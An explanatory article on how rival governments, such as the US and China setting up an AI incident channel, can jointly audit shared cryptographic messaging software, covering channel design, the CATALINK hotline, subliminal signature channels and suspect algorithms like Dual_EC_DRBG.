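# How rival governments can audit shared cryptographic protocol software

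## What rival governments need to know about shared protocol code

A cryptographic protocol is a fixed series of steps by which computers exchange messages so that outsiders cannot read, alter or forge them. People who use these protocols on phones and in web browsers mostly trust the software without checking it, but rival governments can't do that. If two of them want to use the same protocol, each may have to install software the other wrote, and each has to assume the other would hide something in it given the chance. In mutual auditing, each government checks for itself that the software does what its authors claim and nothing else.

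### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China may soon need to audit shared protocol software. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Each published its own text, with one sentence about the channel. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the seventh of eight items covers the channel and a new AI Dialogue, a series of talks on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of the White House's fact sheet of 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). That wording is almost the same as China's, but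 has "SI incidents" where the Chinese text has "AI incidents". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the texts probably differ in vocabulary, not scope. The White House promised the next round of talks "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

The plan came out of trade negotiations. A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as part of that weekend's discussions, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). China's commerce ministry likewise said the first AI dialogue was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Separately, the two militaries are working on a memorandum about crisis communication. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy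 (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They were writing a few hours before the fact sheet came out, but the two sides then made separate announcements rather than signing a joint document.

Bessent said more about the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel is meant to let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. This probably means that each government would report problems with its own country's AI. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release.

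Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called there for the two countries to address AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules for the technology. A day later Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the channel. He did say that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The channel would have to work between governments that talk about each other this way.

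In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither announcement specifies whether the channel will carry speech, text or data, how it will encrypt them, or who will write the software. It could be a telephone line with hardly any shared code, or it could resemble CATALINK, a crisis communication system that the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that published Kelly and colleagues' article, has been developing. If the channel carries written messages, somebody will have to write a program for them, and the other side will have to decide whether to run it.

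### State A's program and State B's three fears

In a hypothetical case, one government, State A, has written a messaging program for a channel of this kind and offered it to another, State B, which has to decide whether to use it. When an officer types a warning, the program encrypts it, adds a digital signature (a value that only the holder of the sender's secret key can produce, and that the receiver can check) and sends it to the other capital. There, a second copy of the program checks the signature, decrypts the message and displays it. The program has 5,000 lines, or about a hundred printed pages.

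State B has three things to fear:

- The program leaks State B's secrets. It handles State B's secret keys and sees every draft, including the ones that an officer types and then deletes. It could smuggle pieces of these out inside messages that look normal.
- The program misreports. It could drop a warning, change a figure in it, or show "delivered" for a message that never arrived. In a crisis a false alarm may do as much harm as silence.
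- The program gives State A a way into State B's networks. State A might be able to send a specially built message that takes control of the receiving computer, and then move on from there to other machines.

Although State A wrote the code, it also has something to fear from sharing it. State B's experts will study the program closely, and if they find an honest mistake, they may keep quiet and use it against State A's copy. A flaw in shared code threatens everyone who runs it, unless only the flaw's author can exploit it, for example because triggering it takes a secret key. State B should expect a competent adversary to plant this kind of flaw.

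State B can test the program by installing it on an isolated computer, sending thousands of messages through it and watching what happens. This is worth doing because it would catch ordinary mistakes, but passing the tests is weak evidence against sabotage. Suppose the program behaves perfectly until it receives a message that begins with one particular sequence of 16 bytes. There are 2^128 possible 16-byte sequences, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Testing can show that the program does what State A claims, but State B has to examine the code to find out whether it does anything else.

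### Certification and authentication

Arms control specialists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. A radiation detector could settle the matter, but the full measurement would also reveal how the host country designs its warheads. One answer is to enclose the detector in equipment that shows only a green or a red light. The host then needs assurance that nothing except the light gets out, and specialists call this certification. The inspector needs assurance that the green light comes from the measurement and not from a hidden switch, which they call authentication. (In cryptography the same word usually means checking who sent a message. Here it has the arms control sense.)

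The two aims conflict because giving the inspector more freedom to take the equipment apart makes authentication easier but also gives the host more reason to worry about what the inspector learned or left behind.

With the message program, each state is both host and inspector. State B hosts its own computer, which holds its secrets, and inspects whatever that computer displays about State A. Its fears of leaks and break-ins both concern certification, since an intruder inside the network can steal far more than a message could leak. Its fear of misreporting concerns authentication.

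One large advantage of software over a radiation detector is that each state can examine its own copy. The detector is a single object, and either state could tamper with it if left alone with it for a night. A program is a file, so State B can take a copy home and examine it with methods it would never show State A, without changing State A's copy. The two states then need a way to confirm that the file they examined is the file they will use.

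### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. One line of State A's program might be:

`if (length > 512) reject(message);`

This line makes the program reject any message longer than 512 bytes. A processor cannot run the text directly, so another program, the compiler, translates it into a binary, a file of numbers that the processor executes as instructions. The compiler and the other programs used to build the binary make up the toolchain.

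Binaries are very hard for people to read. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and usually names such as `length`. One line of source may become several instructions, which the compiler then rearranges for speed. Specialists can recover much of the meaning, but slowly. Auditors therefore mostly read the source code, but the computer runs only the binary, so somebody has to check the compilation step.

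Auditors compare files using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If one letter in the file changes, the hash changes completely. Officials from each government can calculate the hash of their own copy and read the characters out over the telephone. If the characters match, the two sides can treat their files as identical. This works only if nobody can create two different files with the same hash. Researchers have done so for two older methods, MD5 and SHA-1, so the choice of method matters. A matching hash is also no evidence that a file is safe, because both governments can hold identical copies of a rigged program.

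### The four claims an audit has to cover

Before the source code there is the specification, the precise statement of what the protocol or program must do. State B can rely on the program only if all four of these claims hold:

1. The specification is sound, meaning that a program which followed it exactly would be safe to use.
2. The source code matches the specification, with nothing missing and nothing extra.
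3. The binary matches the source code.
4. The machine runs that binary and no other.

They form a chain, and a break at any point defeats good work everywhere else.

An unsound specification can cause a false alarm even when the software implements it correctly. For example, a specification might require a valid signature on every message but no date or serial number. Anyone who recorded a genuine warning in March could then send the same bytes again in June, and State B's computer would display a new warning with a valid signature. Reviewers would find that the source code matches the specification and that the binary is the right one, because the flaw is in the specification itself.

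Now suppose the specification is good and requires the program to reject messages longer than 512 bytes. The line of source code above doesn't enforce this limit, although it appears to, because `length` is the number the sender wrote at the top of the message, not the number of bytes that arrived. A few lines later, the program copies in everything that arrived. A sender who declares 100 bytes and transmits 5,000 will overwrite neighbouring parts of the computer's memory, and a skilled sender may be able to place their own instructions there. Both governments can compile this source code with honest tools and get identical binaries with identical hashes, but this confirms only that they have the same program, including its flaw.

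A mismatch between source code and binary is harder to notice because the source code that reviewers read is clean. State A could hand over 5,000 faultless lines of source code with a binary built from those lines plus twenty more. The program normally pads short messages with random bytes so that an eavesdropper can't learn anything from their length. The twenty extra lines replace those bytes with encrypted pieces of State B's secret key. State B's reviewers couldn't find this by studying the source code, and checking the hash wouldn't help because State A announced the hash of the altered binary. State B would be safer compiling the source code itself, although a rigged compiler can insert code that isn't in the source.

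Finally, even if State B's audit was accurate, the computer may run a different program from the one it audited. Suppose the correct binary is on State B's disk and its hash matches. But State A also supplied the computer, and the computer's startup software loads a different program from a hidden part of the disk. When an officer checks which program is running, the same startup software returns the approved hash.

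State B can remove much of this last risk by buying its computer itself, but it can't do the same for the computer in State A's capital. Leaks from State B's machine and break-ins through it depend on the copy that State B runs, regardless of what State A has installed. Misreporting, however, can also come from State A's copy. If the protocol returns a receipt when a duty officer opens a warning, State A could alter its copy to return the receipt immediately, with nobody at the desk, and State B would believe that its warning had reached a person.

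If State B is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts are independent, it is only about 81% sure of all four together (0.95⁴). If it is 99.9% sure of three claims and 70% sure of the other, it is just under 70% sure of all four, and further work on the three strong claims will barely raise that figure. Auditors can seldom give honest percentages for these claims. Still, a government with a limited number of experts should have them work on the claim it is least sure of, even if its best tools are for one of the others.

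## Choosing a channel design that leaves little code to audit jointly

State B should consider whether it needs State A's 5,000 lines of code before assigning anyone to read them. Most of its fears come from running a program that its adversary wrote. If State B can write its own program and still exchange messages with State A, most of the joint audit becomes unnecessary. The design of the channel determines whether this is possible. A quick way to compare designs is to ask what State A would learn by secretly rigging its own copy of the software.

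### Text messages between separately built devices

The simplest design is a pair of devices that exchange short written messages. The two governments agree on a public specification, and each builds its own device and writes its own software to match it. If State A rigs its device to copy every incoming message to its intelligence service, State B loses nothing, because it sent those messages for State A to read. State B's keys, drafts and deleted text stay on its own device, which State A never touched. State A could also pass the messages to a third country, but no software audit would stop that, because State A could copy them by other means.

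State A can still send false statements or false receipts. State B should treat a receipt as a statement by State A, and telephone if the answer matters.

The joint work is mostly on the specification. It has to fix the position and meaning of every byte, the encryption method, the serial numbers and dates that stop anyone from replaying an old warning, and what a device does with a message that breaks the rules. If the specification has a field for the time of an incident but doesn't name a time zone, a Chinese and an American device could record the same incident 12 or 13 hours apart. The two sides can catch many such gaps by exchanging sample messages and checking that both devices interpret them the same way. The specification might take a few dozen pages, and experts from both states can argue over it in one room without revealing anything secret.

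Each state still has to audit its own software, but it can do so in private, with its own methods, on code written by programmers it chose.

### Joint calculations on secret inputs

Two governments may want to compare secrets without revealing them, such as their counts of AI incidents or lists of stolen AI models. They can't do this by text message, but secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

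Suppose State A has recorded 7 serious incidents this year and State B has recorded 5, and they want to know the total. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. State A picks a random number, 60, and sends State B 47, because 60 + 47 = 107, or 07. State B picks 81 at random and sends State A 24, because 81 + 24 = 105, or 05. Neither 47 nor 24 reveals anything by itself, because the number it was paired with is random and secret. State A adds the two numbers it now holds, 60 and 24, and gets 84. State B adds 81 and 47 and gets 128, or 28. They exchange these results and add them to get the total, 84 + 28 = 112, or 12.

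This version works only if both sides follow the rules. State A could announce 86 instead of 84, so that State B arrives at 14 while State A knows the true total. Protocols designed to withstand cheating attach to each number a check value calculated with a secret key that neither side holds in full. If State A changes 84 to 86, it can produce the matching check value only by a lucky guess, and State B's software stops if the values don't match.

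If a protocol of this kind is sound and State B's own software follows it, State A cannot learn more about State B's input than the agreed result reveals, even by rigging its own copy. State B therefore never needs to see State A's code. The two states work together on checking the specification, which requires specialist mathematicians, and on choosing what the protocol outputs.

The two governments need to choose the output carefully, because in this example the total reveals each state's count to the other. State A can work out State B's count without cheating by subtracting its own 7 from 12. They could agree to learn only whether the total is above 10, but State A would still learn that State B had at least 4 incidents. If State A is allowed to repeat the calculation with invented inputs, each answer can halve the remaining range, and ten runs are enough to find a number between 0 and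 1,023. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of runs as well as the output.

Even a protocol that withstands cheating can't stop a government from entering a false number at the start, and it generally can't stop one from quitting once it has the result, leaving the other without it. The protocol's extra machinery would also be unnecessary for sending a warning, since State B wants State A to read the message.

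### An enclave holding both sides' secrets

Secure multiparty computation often multiplies the computing required by thousands, so it is impractical for very large calculations. Suppose State B wants to test State A's unreleased AI model with secret questions, but neither state will hand over its secret to the other. They could instead load the model and the questions into an enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, and let only the test scores out.

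In this design, one program handles both states' secrets. State A could rig the program or the processor it runs on to get State B's questions, and State B could do the same to get State A's model. Neither government has its own copy of the program to rely on, so they have to jointly audit all the code in the enclave, the toolchain that built it, the processor, and the attestation (the hardware's signed statement of which program is running). The libraries that run a large AI model can contain millions of lines of code, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves.

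Governments that want both a warning channel and joint model tests should build them separately, because otherwise the warning channel has to wait for an audit that may never finish.

### Shared mistakes in separate programs

Separately written programs protect the two states only if their programmers work independently. Specifications often come with reference code, a working example that programmers can consult. State B's programmers may copy it under a deadline, and any flaw in it will then be in both countries' devices. If State A wrote the reference code, it may already know about the flaw.

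Libraries, ready-made code that programmers build into their own, create the same problem. In *Security at Extreme Scales* (2019), Eric Grosse, who used to run security engineering at Google, called these dependencies collectively the biggest risk in the software supply chain. He pointed to event-stream, a JavaScript library through which an attacker had recently slipped malicious code into other people's programs. Signed source code and a trustworthy compiler would not have helped, because the malicious code arrived by the normal route. He recommended using as few dependencies as possible and reviewing every change.

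State B could write the part that reads incoming messages without looking at the reference code. It could then feed a few million random messages to both programs and investigate every case where the results differ. This would expose mistakes that only one program contains, but not mistakes they share. Encryption is harder to write from scratch, since amateurs' versions often leak keys in subtle ways. State B would probably do better to take that part from a well-studied library, preferably a different one from State A's.

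### Attacks through incoming messages

Even if State B writes all its own code, its program has to process bytes that State A chose. The false-length attack described earlier would work just as well if the flaw in State B's code were accidental.

Encryption lets a device reject messages from anyone without the right key before it does anything else with them. But State A has the key, so a hostile message from State A would still reach the code that processes accepted messages. That code needs to be as small as possible, and the message format largely determines its size.

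One possible format is exactly 512 bytes long: 8 for a serial number, 8 for the date and time, 2 for the type of incident, 478 for text and 16 for an authentication tag, which shows that the sender had the key. Blanks fill any unused space. Since every message has the same length, there is no length field for an attacker to falsify. The program checks that the message is 512 bytes long, that the tag is correct and that each character of text is on an approved list. These checks take perhaps a few dozen lines of code, not counting the encryption. Chinese text could be sent in the old telegraph code, which gives each character a four-digit number, so 478 bytes would hold 119 characters.

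Grosse would also rule out file formats with active content (instructions that the receiving computer carries out, such as macros in an office document) and web browsers that run JavaScript. Ordinary images are a risk too, because the code that decompresses them can run to thousands of lines, all processing bytes from the adversary.

State B can also limit what an attacker gains from a break-in by putting a one-way link, or data diode, in front of a computer that only receives messages. The link is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. An intruder who took over the computer couldn't send anything back or move on to other machines. He could make it display a false message, but State A can send false messages anyway.

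Officers would write their replies on a second computer, with a link that only lets data out. This machine would hold State B's drafts, and nothing from State A would reach it. If each direction has its own key, the receiving computer holds only the key for State A's messages, which State A already has.

This design is less convenient because the receiving computer can't return automatic receipts or request a damaged message again, so State A has to send everything several times and State B's officer has to type an acknowledgement on the other machine. The protection also fails if somebody carries a USB stick from one computer to the other.

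### CATALINK's device, broker and network

CATALINK is an attempt to apply these ideas to a hotline for the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. It is meant to supplement existing hotlines, not replace them. The project grew out of a workshop at Stanford in January 2019, where Grosse suggested a new approach to hotlines. Participants in a second workshop that October worked out the design. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, describes it in detail.

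Leaders would write on the Puck, a small computer built only to encrypt and send short texts. The Puck connects to the Broker, which picks a route for each message. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, the Broker would switch between satellites, commercial networks, fibre-optic lines and radio. If all of these failed, it would fall back on the ROCCS (Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System), a mesh network in which messages can hop between relays along many paths. Starting the Puck, then writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message, would take about ten minutes at best.

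Dividing the system into parts keeps secrets away from most of the equipment. The sender's Puck encrypts the message and the recipient's Puck decrypts it, so the Broker and the network carry only encrypted text. A state that rigged a relay could delay or drop messages, but it couldn't read them or change them undetected. It might still learn something from the timing of messages, so the designers want a constant stream of encrypted traffic to hide the real ones. Grosse considered secrecy and integrity the easy part of building a hotline. He expected more trouble from traffic analysis, attempts to block the system, and helping devices find each other.

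The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* explains that governments would build their own CATALINK devices from the published design and buy the parts from suppliers they trust, including domestic ones. Only the ROCCS would need shared ownership and joint maintenance. Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) that trying to impose hardware on states was "not gonna go anywhere".

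The project publishes its code for everyone. If all nine states load the same program onto their Pucks, a flaw in it reaches all nine, wherever they made the hardware. Grosse accepts this risk deliberately. He wants engineers from rival militaries to write and review the code together, and wants the review to be strong enough that the United States could comfortably run software its adversaries had written. He argued that countries that stayed out would probably set the system up wrongly because they didn't understand it.

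Joint review exposes a program to more hostile readers than any government could hire, but separately written programs have the advantage of not all failing at once. A government that wants that advantage could write its own message handling, using CATALINK's published protocol documents as the specification.

Some features of the design would enlarge the code that has to withstand hostile messages. *Last Chance* allows for images and possibly voice as well as text. It also has the recipient's Puck send a read receipt after decrypting a message, which would be impossible over a purely one-way link. Another proposal could shrink the code. To save time, pairs of users would store a set of messages they had agreed on and translated in advance. The sender could then transmit just a number, and the receiving program would only have to check that the number is on the list.

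### CATALINK's keys and ciphers

Before two leaders could use CATALINK, their representatives would have to meet in person to exchange keys. A key is a series of characters that each side enters into its device. If all nine states wanted to communicate with one another, they would need 36 exchanges, one for each pair.

These keys are symmetric, so the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. Most internet software instead uses public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret without meeting. A large quantum computer could break its older forms, which are still common. Two governments can easily arrange a meeting to exchange keys, and Washington and Moscow also exchanged keys in advance for their first hotline. Exchanging keys in person avoids a good deal of complicated code.

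This design has two drawbacks. If a spy copies a key, the states have to meet again to replace it, unless they brought spares. Because sender and receiver hold the same key, either could have produced any message, so neither can prove to a third country who wrote it. The digital signatures in State A's program would allow that proof.

Grosse explained his choice of ciphers, or encryption methods, in a 2019 paper, "Hotline Cryptography". In the accompanying podcast, *Security Through Simplicity*, Grosse (2020) described the aim as a system "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors". Each sender would choose its own cipher from those that perform authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any change to it. One candidate is AES-256-GCM, based on an American standard, but a Chinese sender could use a Chinese cipher. *Last Chance* calls the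 American standard "aging" and leaves it optional to encourage other countries to take part.

Letting each state choose its own cipher avoids an argument over whose cipher everyone must trust, but it adds code. To read State A's messages, State B's device needs a program for State A's cipher, and with nine states a device might need nine such programs. State B can write these programs itself from the ciphers' public descriptions. State A's choice also affects State B's security, because if State A picks a weak cipher, a third country might forge a warning that State B's device accepts as genuine.

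### How much of CATALINK exists

The code is in a public repository called *hotline*, under the account name n2vi. The repository describes the files as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages and is still far from a real product. They include one document on the protocol between Pucks, another on the protocol between a Puck and the network, and two pieces of software. The licence allows anyone to use them for any purpose, so two governments could build an AI incident channel from them without asking permission. That would depart from n2vi's view that only national leaders and their designated successors should use CATALINK.

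Mathematical proofs that the software works have been part of the plan from early on. *Formally Verified* (2020), an Institute for Security and Technology podcast with Adam Wick, a specialist in secure operating systems, presented them as crucial to the design. Two years later, Reiner was still talking about getting the code ready for that process. The institute also uses the future tense in its answers about formal methods and about inviting outside teams to attack the system. However, the latest edition of its *The CATALINK Brief* treats the proofs as already ensuring reliability and promises that users will know where any bugs may lie. Nothing in the repository's description supports either statement, so a government should treat both as goals.

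No nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted the system, although the Swiss and German foreign ministries pay for its development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (July 2026) calls CATALINK a blueprint and concedes that the political moment for such a channel "may feel far off". Reiner thought the obstacle was more political than technical. He expected governments to be incredulous when a Californian non-profit offered a device for their president to use in a nuclear crisis.

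n2vi calls the project an exploration of "just how small we can make such a system," but neither the repository's front page nor the Institute's brief gives a line count. An auditor also has to consider the software underneath the Puck's own program. *Last Chance* proposes seL4 as the Puck's kernel, the core of its operating system. seL4 has about 10,000 lines, while a conventional system may have 25 million. Adding State A's 5,000-line program brings the total to 15,000 lines, or about 300 printed pages, not counting the code that starts the machine and the drivers for the keyboard, screen and network connection. The prototype's message handling is also written in Go, a programming language that builds tens of thousands of lines of supporting code into every program. Rewriting it in a language that needs less supporting code might reduce the audit more than shortening the program itself.

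## Agreeing on algorithms and closing hidden channels in the protocol

State A's specification requires the program to pick a fresh random number for every signature. State B's reviewers may confirm that the code does so, but that number could carry State B's secrets to State A. The specification might also prescribe a random number generator whose output State A can predict. Code review won't catch either trap, because both are in the specification. The two governments have to look for them there, preferably before anyone writes a program.

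### The missile count and ten hidden bits

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered this kind of trap in an arms control proposal. Simmons recounted in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and sign its answer so that the Americans couldn't forge it. According to ScienceBlogs, the Soviets would build the cryptographic part of the unit. They would receive 1,000 signed answers and count those that reported a missile, but only the Americans would know which answer came from which silo.

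The plan was safe only if each answer carried a single bit, missile or no missile. Ten bits can take 2^10 = 1,024 values, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. If the Soviet-built part could slip ten extra bits into each signature, one round of answers would give Moscow a list of targets, while the Americans would see only true answers with valid signatures.

Simmons called this a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) illustrates it with a cipher that has two secret encryption keys but one decryption key. A message encrypted with either secret key decrypts correctly, so a host who checks it finds nothing wrong. A receiver who has both secret keys can tell which one the sender used, and that choice conveys one hidden bit.

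The history behind Simmons's methods is less certain than the mathematics, which he published in the 1980s and anyone can check. Klaus Schmeh, who told the story on ScienceBlogs in 2018, couldn't reconstruct how the original attack worked. Simmons had written his account about 20 years after the events, partly from notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers also pointed out that the SALT II arms treaty didn't require cuts to the Minuteman force, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with a later missile, the MX. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, reportedly thought the attack would work in theory but would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the protocol, apparently because of its cost.

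### How a signature carries hidden bits

Many signature methods mix a random number into each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures. An honest program uses the first random number it draws. State A's program could leak State B's secret key by choosing more carefully:

1. It takes ten bits of the secret key and scrambles them in a way that only State A can undo, so that they look random.
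2. It draws a random number and calculates the signature.
3. If the last ten bits of the signature match the scrambled bits, it sends the message. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

This takes 1,024 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in a fraction of a second. The resulting signature is valid, and State A reads the hidden bits off its end. Leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 signatures. Even a channel meant for emergencies carries regular messages, because operators have to test it. The Washington-Moscow hotline carried a test message every hour, according to the NSA's in-house magazine Cryptolog (1983). At that rate, State A would have the whole key in little more than a day.

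Other methods leak much more at once. Simmons's 1985 paper showed how to do this with a signature method by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. It uses a public prime number p and a public base w. The signer has a secret key u and publishes w^u, keeping only the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer draws a random number r and calculates the first half of the signature, x, as the remainder of w^r after division by p. The second half, y, has to satisfy

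`m = u·x + r·y`

where both sides need only have the same remainder after division by p − 1.

For a small example, suppose p = 23, w = 5, u = 3 and m = 10, and the signer draws r = 7. Then x = 17, because 5^7 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. And y = 13, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 22. The signature is (17, 13).

A receiver who knows the secret key u can solve the equation for r, so the sender can use a hidden message as r and the receiver will recover all of it. Anyone who knows r can likewise solve for u. If State A can predict that r will be 7, for example, it can work out that u must be 3. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the equation is just as easy to solve. A single signature with a predictable r therefore reveals State B's signing key to State A, which could then forge State B's warnings and read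 whatever the program hides in r from then on.

In ElGamal's method, anyone who can read the full-size hidden channel can also forge the sender's signature, so the sender would have to trust the reader completely. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) explains that DSA, a later American standard, has channels that avoid this and other drawbacks, though no single channel avoids them all. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At that rate, two signatures could carry a 256-bit key.

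### Leaving the program nothing to choose

The most direct remedy is a signature method that accepts only one signature for each message. RSA, an older method, has this property if the specification also fixes how to pad the message. But a large quantum computer would break RSA, and the newer NIST (the American standards agency) standards meant to resist quantum computers all accept many signatures for the same message.

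Some other signature methods calculate r from the secret key and the message instead of drawing it at random. A program that follows this rule always produces the same signature for the same message. State A can't tell whether State B's program followed the rule, because a signature with a different r would also pass the check. But State B has the key, so it can calculate the signature again on a second computer, with software it wrote itself, and stop the message if the two results differ.

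Two governments that exchange secret keys in person may not need signatures. In the 512-byte message format described earlier, a 16-byte authentication tag replaces them. If the specification uses the serial number instead of the random starting value that many ciphers use, only one tag is correct for a given key, serial number and text.

The rest of the message needs the same treatment. An 8-byte time field can count nanoseconds, and the last nine digits could carry about 30 hidden bits that no officer would look at. The specification should therefore allow only whole minutes. It should also require serial numbers to rise by exactly one. Since unused space holds only blanks, the key, the counter, the clock and what the officer typed then determine every byte. State B's second computer can use these to rebuild each outgoing message and compare it byte for byte with the one State A's program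 produced.

### Choosing or replacing the random numbers

If a protocol does need random numbers, the signing program can choose them together with a checking device that State B built. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed doing this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The signer commits to its number before it sees the checker's, so it can't adjust its own in response.

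A version for ElGamal's method also keeps r secret from the checker. Suppose the signer picks 3. It calculates 5^3, which leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 23, and commits to the 10. The checker then picks 4 and tells the signer, which has to use r = 3 + 4 = 7 and open its commitment to reveal the 10. Since 5^4 leaves a remainder of 4, the first half of the signature has to be the remainder of 10 × 4 = 40, which is 17. The checker can confirm the 17 without being told the signer's 3. With numbers this small it could find the 3 by trial and error, but with real ones it couldn't. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets use a similar method, because their owners also worry that the manufacturer might steal their keys.

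Desmedt's other proposal puts a filter between sender and receiver. The filter multiplies the sender's random values by its own random values before passing them on. The receiver can still confirm who sent the message but can't recover anything hidden in the original values. The filter can't forge messages, so the two states only have to trust it not to help pass hidden information. Desmedt suggested that the host country could run the filter in treaty verification, and noted that the method could be adapted for two filters whose owners distrust each other.

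This would be awkward for an incident channel because the receiver has to send questions and get answers for every message, which is impossible over a one-way link. The exchange also convinces only the receiver, and only while it is happening, so it leaves no signature to show a third country. Desmedt designed a version for signatures but considered it less practical.

### What still leaks

Even with these protections, a rigged program can leak one bit by stopping halfway through the protocol. Desmedt didn't count this as a subliminal channel because the filter would detect it. But if State B's staff treat stoppages as routine faults and try again, the program can keep stopping until it gets random numbers it can use to leak more. State B should investigate the first few stoppages.

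The program can also hide information in a public key when it first creates one. That happens only once, and State B can prevent it by creating its keys on a different machine.

Timing is harder to control. A program that can delay each message by a whole number of seconds from 0 to 63 can leak six bits per message. It could therefore leak a 256-bit key in 43 messages, which would take less than two days with hourly tests. State B's second computer could hold back all outgoing messages and send exactly one each minute, using a dummy message when there is nothing to report. The program could still control the minute in which a real message leaves, but an officer who records the time of sending would probably notice a long delay.

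No protocol can stop a disloyal officer from leaking information through word choice. If State A reads "serious incident" as one signal and "grave incident" as another, a message containing either phrase carries a hidden bit even when the software works correctly.

### Algorithms from a rival's intelligence service

The two governments also have to agree on the algorithms, and each may suspect that the other is withholding something it knows about them. This suspicion has some basis. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the result.

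The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it multiplies the constant P by s to get the next secret number, s′, then multiplies the constant Q by s′ and outputs most of the result. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the constants could predict all later output from one block if they knew a number e for which P = e·Q. That person could try the 65,536 possibilities for the block's missing 16 bits, recover the point s′·Q, and multiply it by e to get s′·P, which contains the generator's next secret number.

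Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA knew e, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that it did. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. In 2012 an intruder made use of the same design by changing the constant Q in the software of firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American company, probably to decrypt their traffic.

State A's program could combine this generator with the signature trick while still following the specification. If the specification requires short messages to be padded with random bytes, State A can decrypt a message, read the padding, work out the generator's secret number and predict the r in the next signature, which gives it State B's signing key.

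Governments have also rejected algorithms in which nobody had found a flaw. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, and later proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. They said the NSA hadn't explained its design choices well enough, and some said openly that they no longer trusted it because of Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO dropped the ciphers from its general standard for lightweight encryption in 2018, though it accepted them for radio tags. No published attack breaks the full version of either cipher. Speck fits into a few dozen lines, so checking an implementation takes an afternoon, but checking the code didn't help the experts decide whether the cipher itself was safe.

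Russia's cipher Kuznyechik, a national standard since 2015, raised a different suspicion. It relies on an S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers had indicated that they found the table by a random search. Léo Perrin, a cryptographer in France, and colleagues analyzed it over several years, and in 2019 Perrin showed that it has a strong algebraic structure: certain groups of inputs linked by multiplication always go to groups of outputs linked by addition. A random search among the roughly 10^507 possible tables would almost certainly not find one with this structure. No published attack exploits the structure, so it may be harmless, but the designers have not convincingly explained its origin. Streebog, Russia's current hash standard, uses the same table.

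State B can avoid some of these disputes by asking for a published reason for every constant. However, a designer can try thousands of plausible formulas, such as ones based on the digits of pi, until one produces a weak constant. The two states can more safely choose the constant together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a hash of the two becomes the constant. Neither state can then steer the result unless it can break the hash.

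The two governments could also use an algorithm designed in neither country. AES, the most widely used cipher, is an American standard, but two Belgians designed it, and it won an open competition in which rival teams tried to break one another's entries. Alternatively, each sender could pick its own cipher, as in CATALINK.

### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

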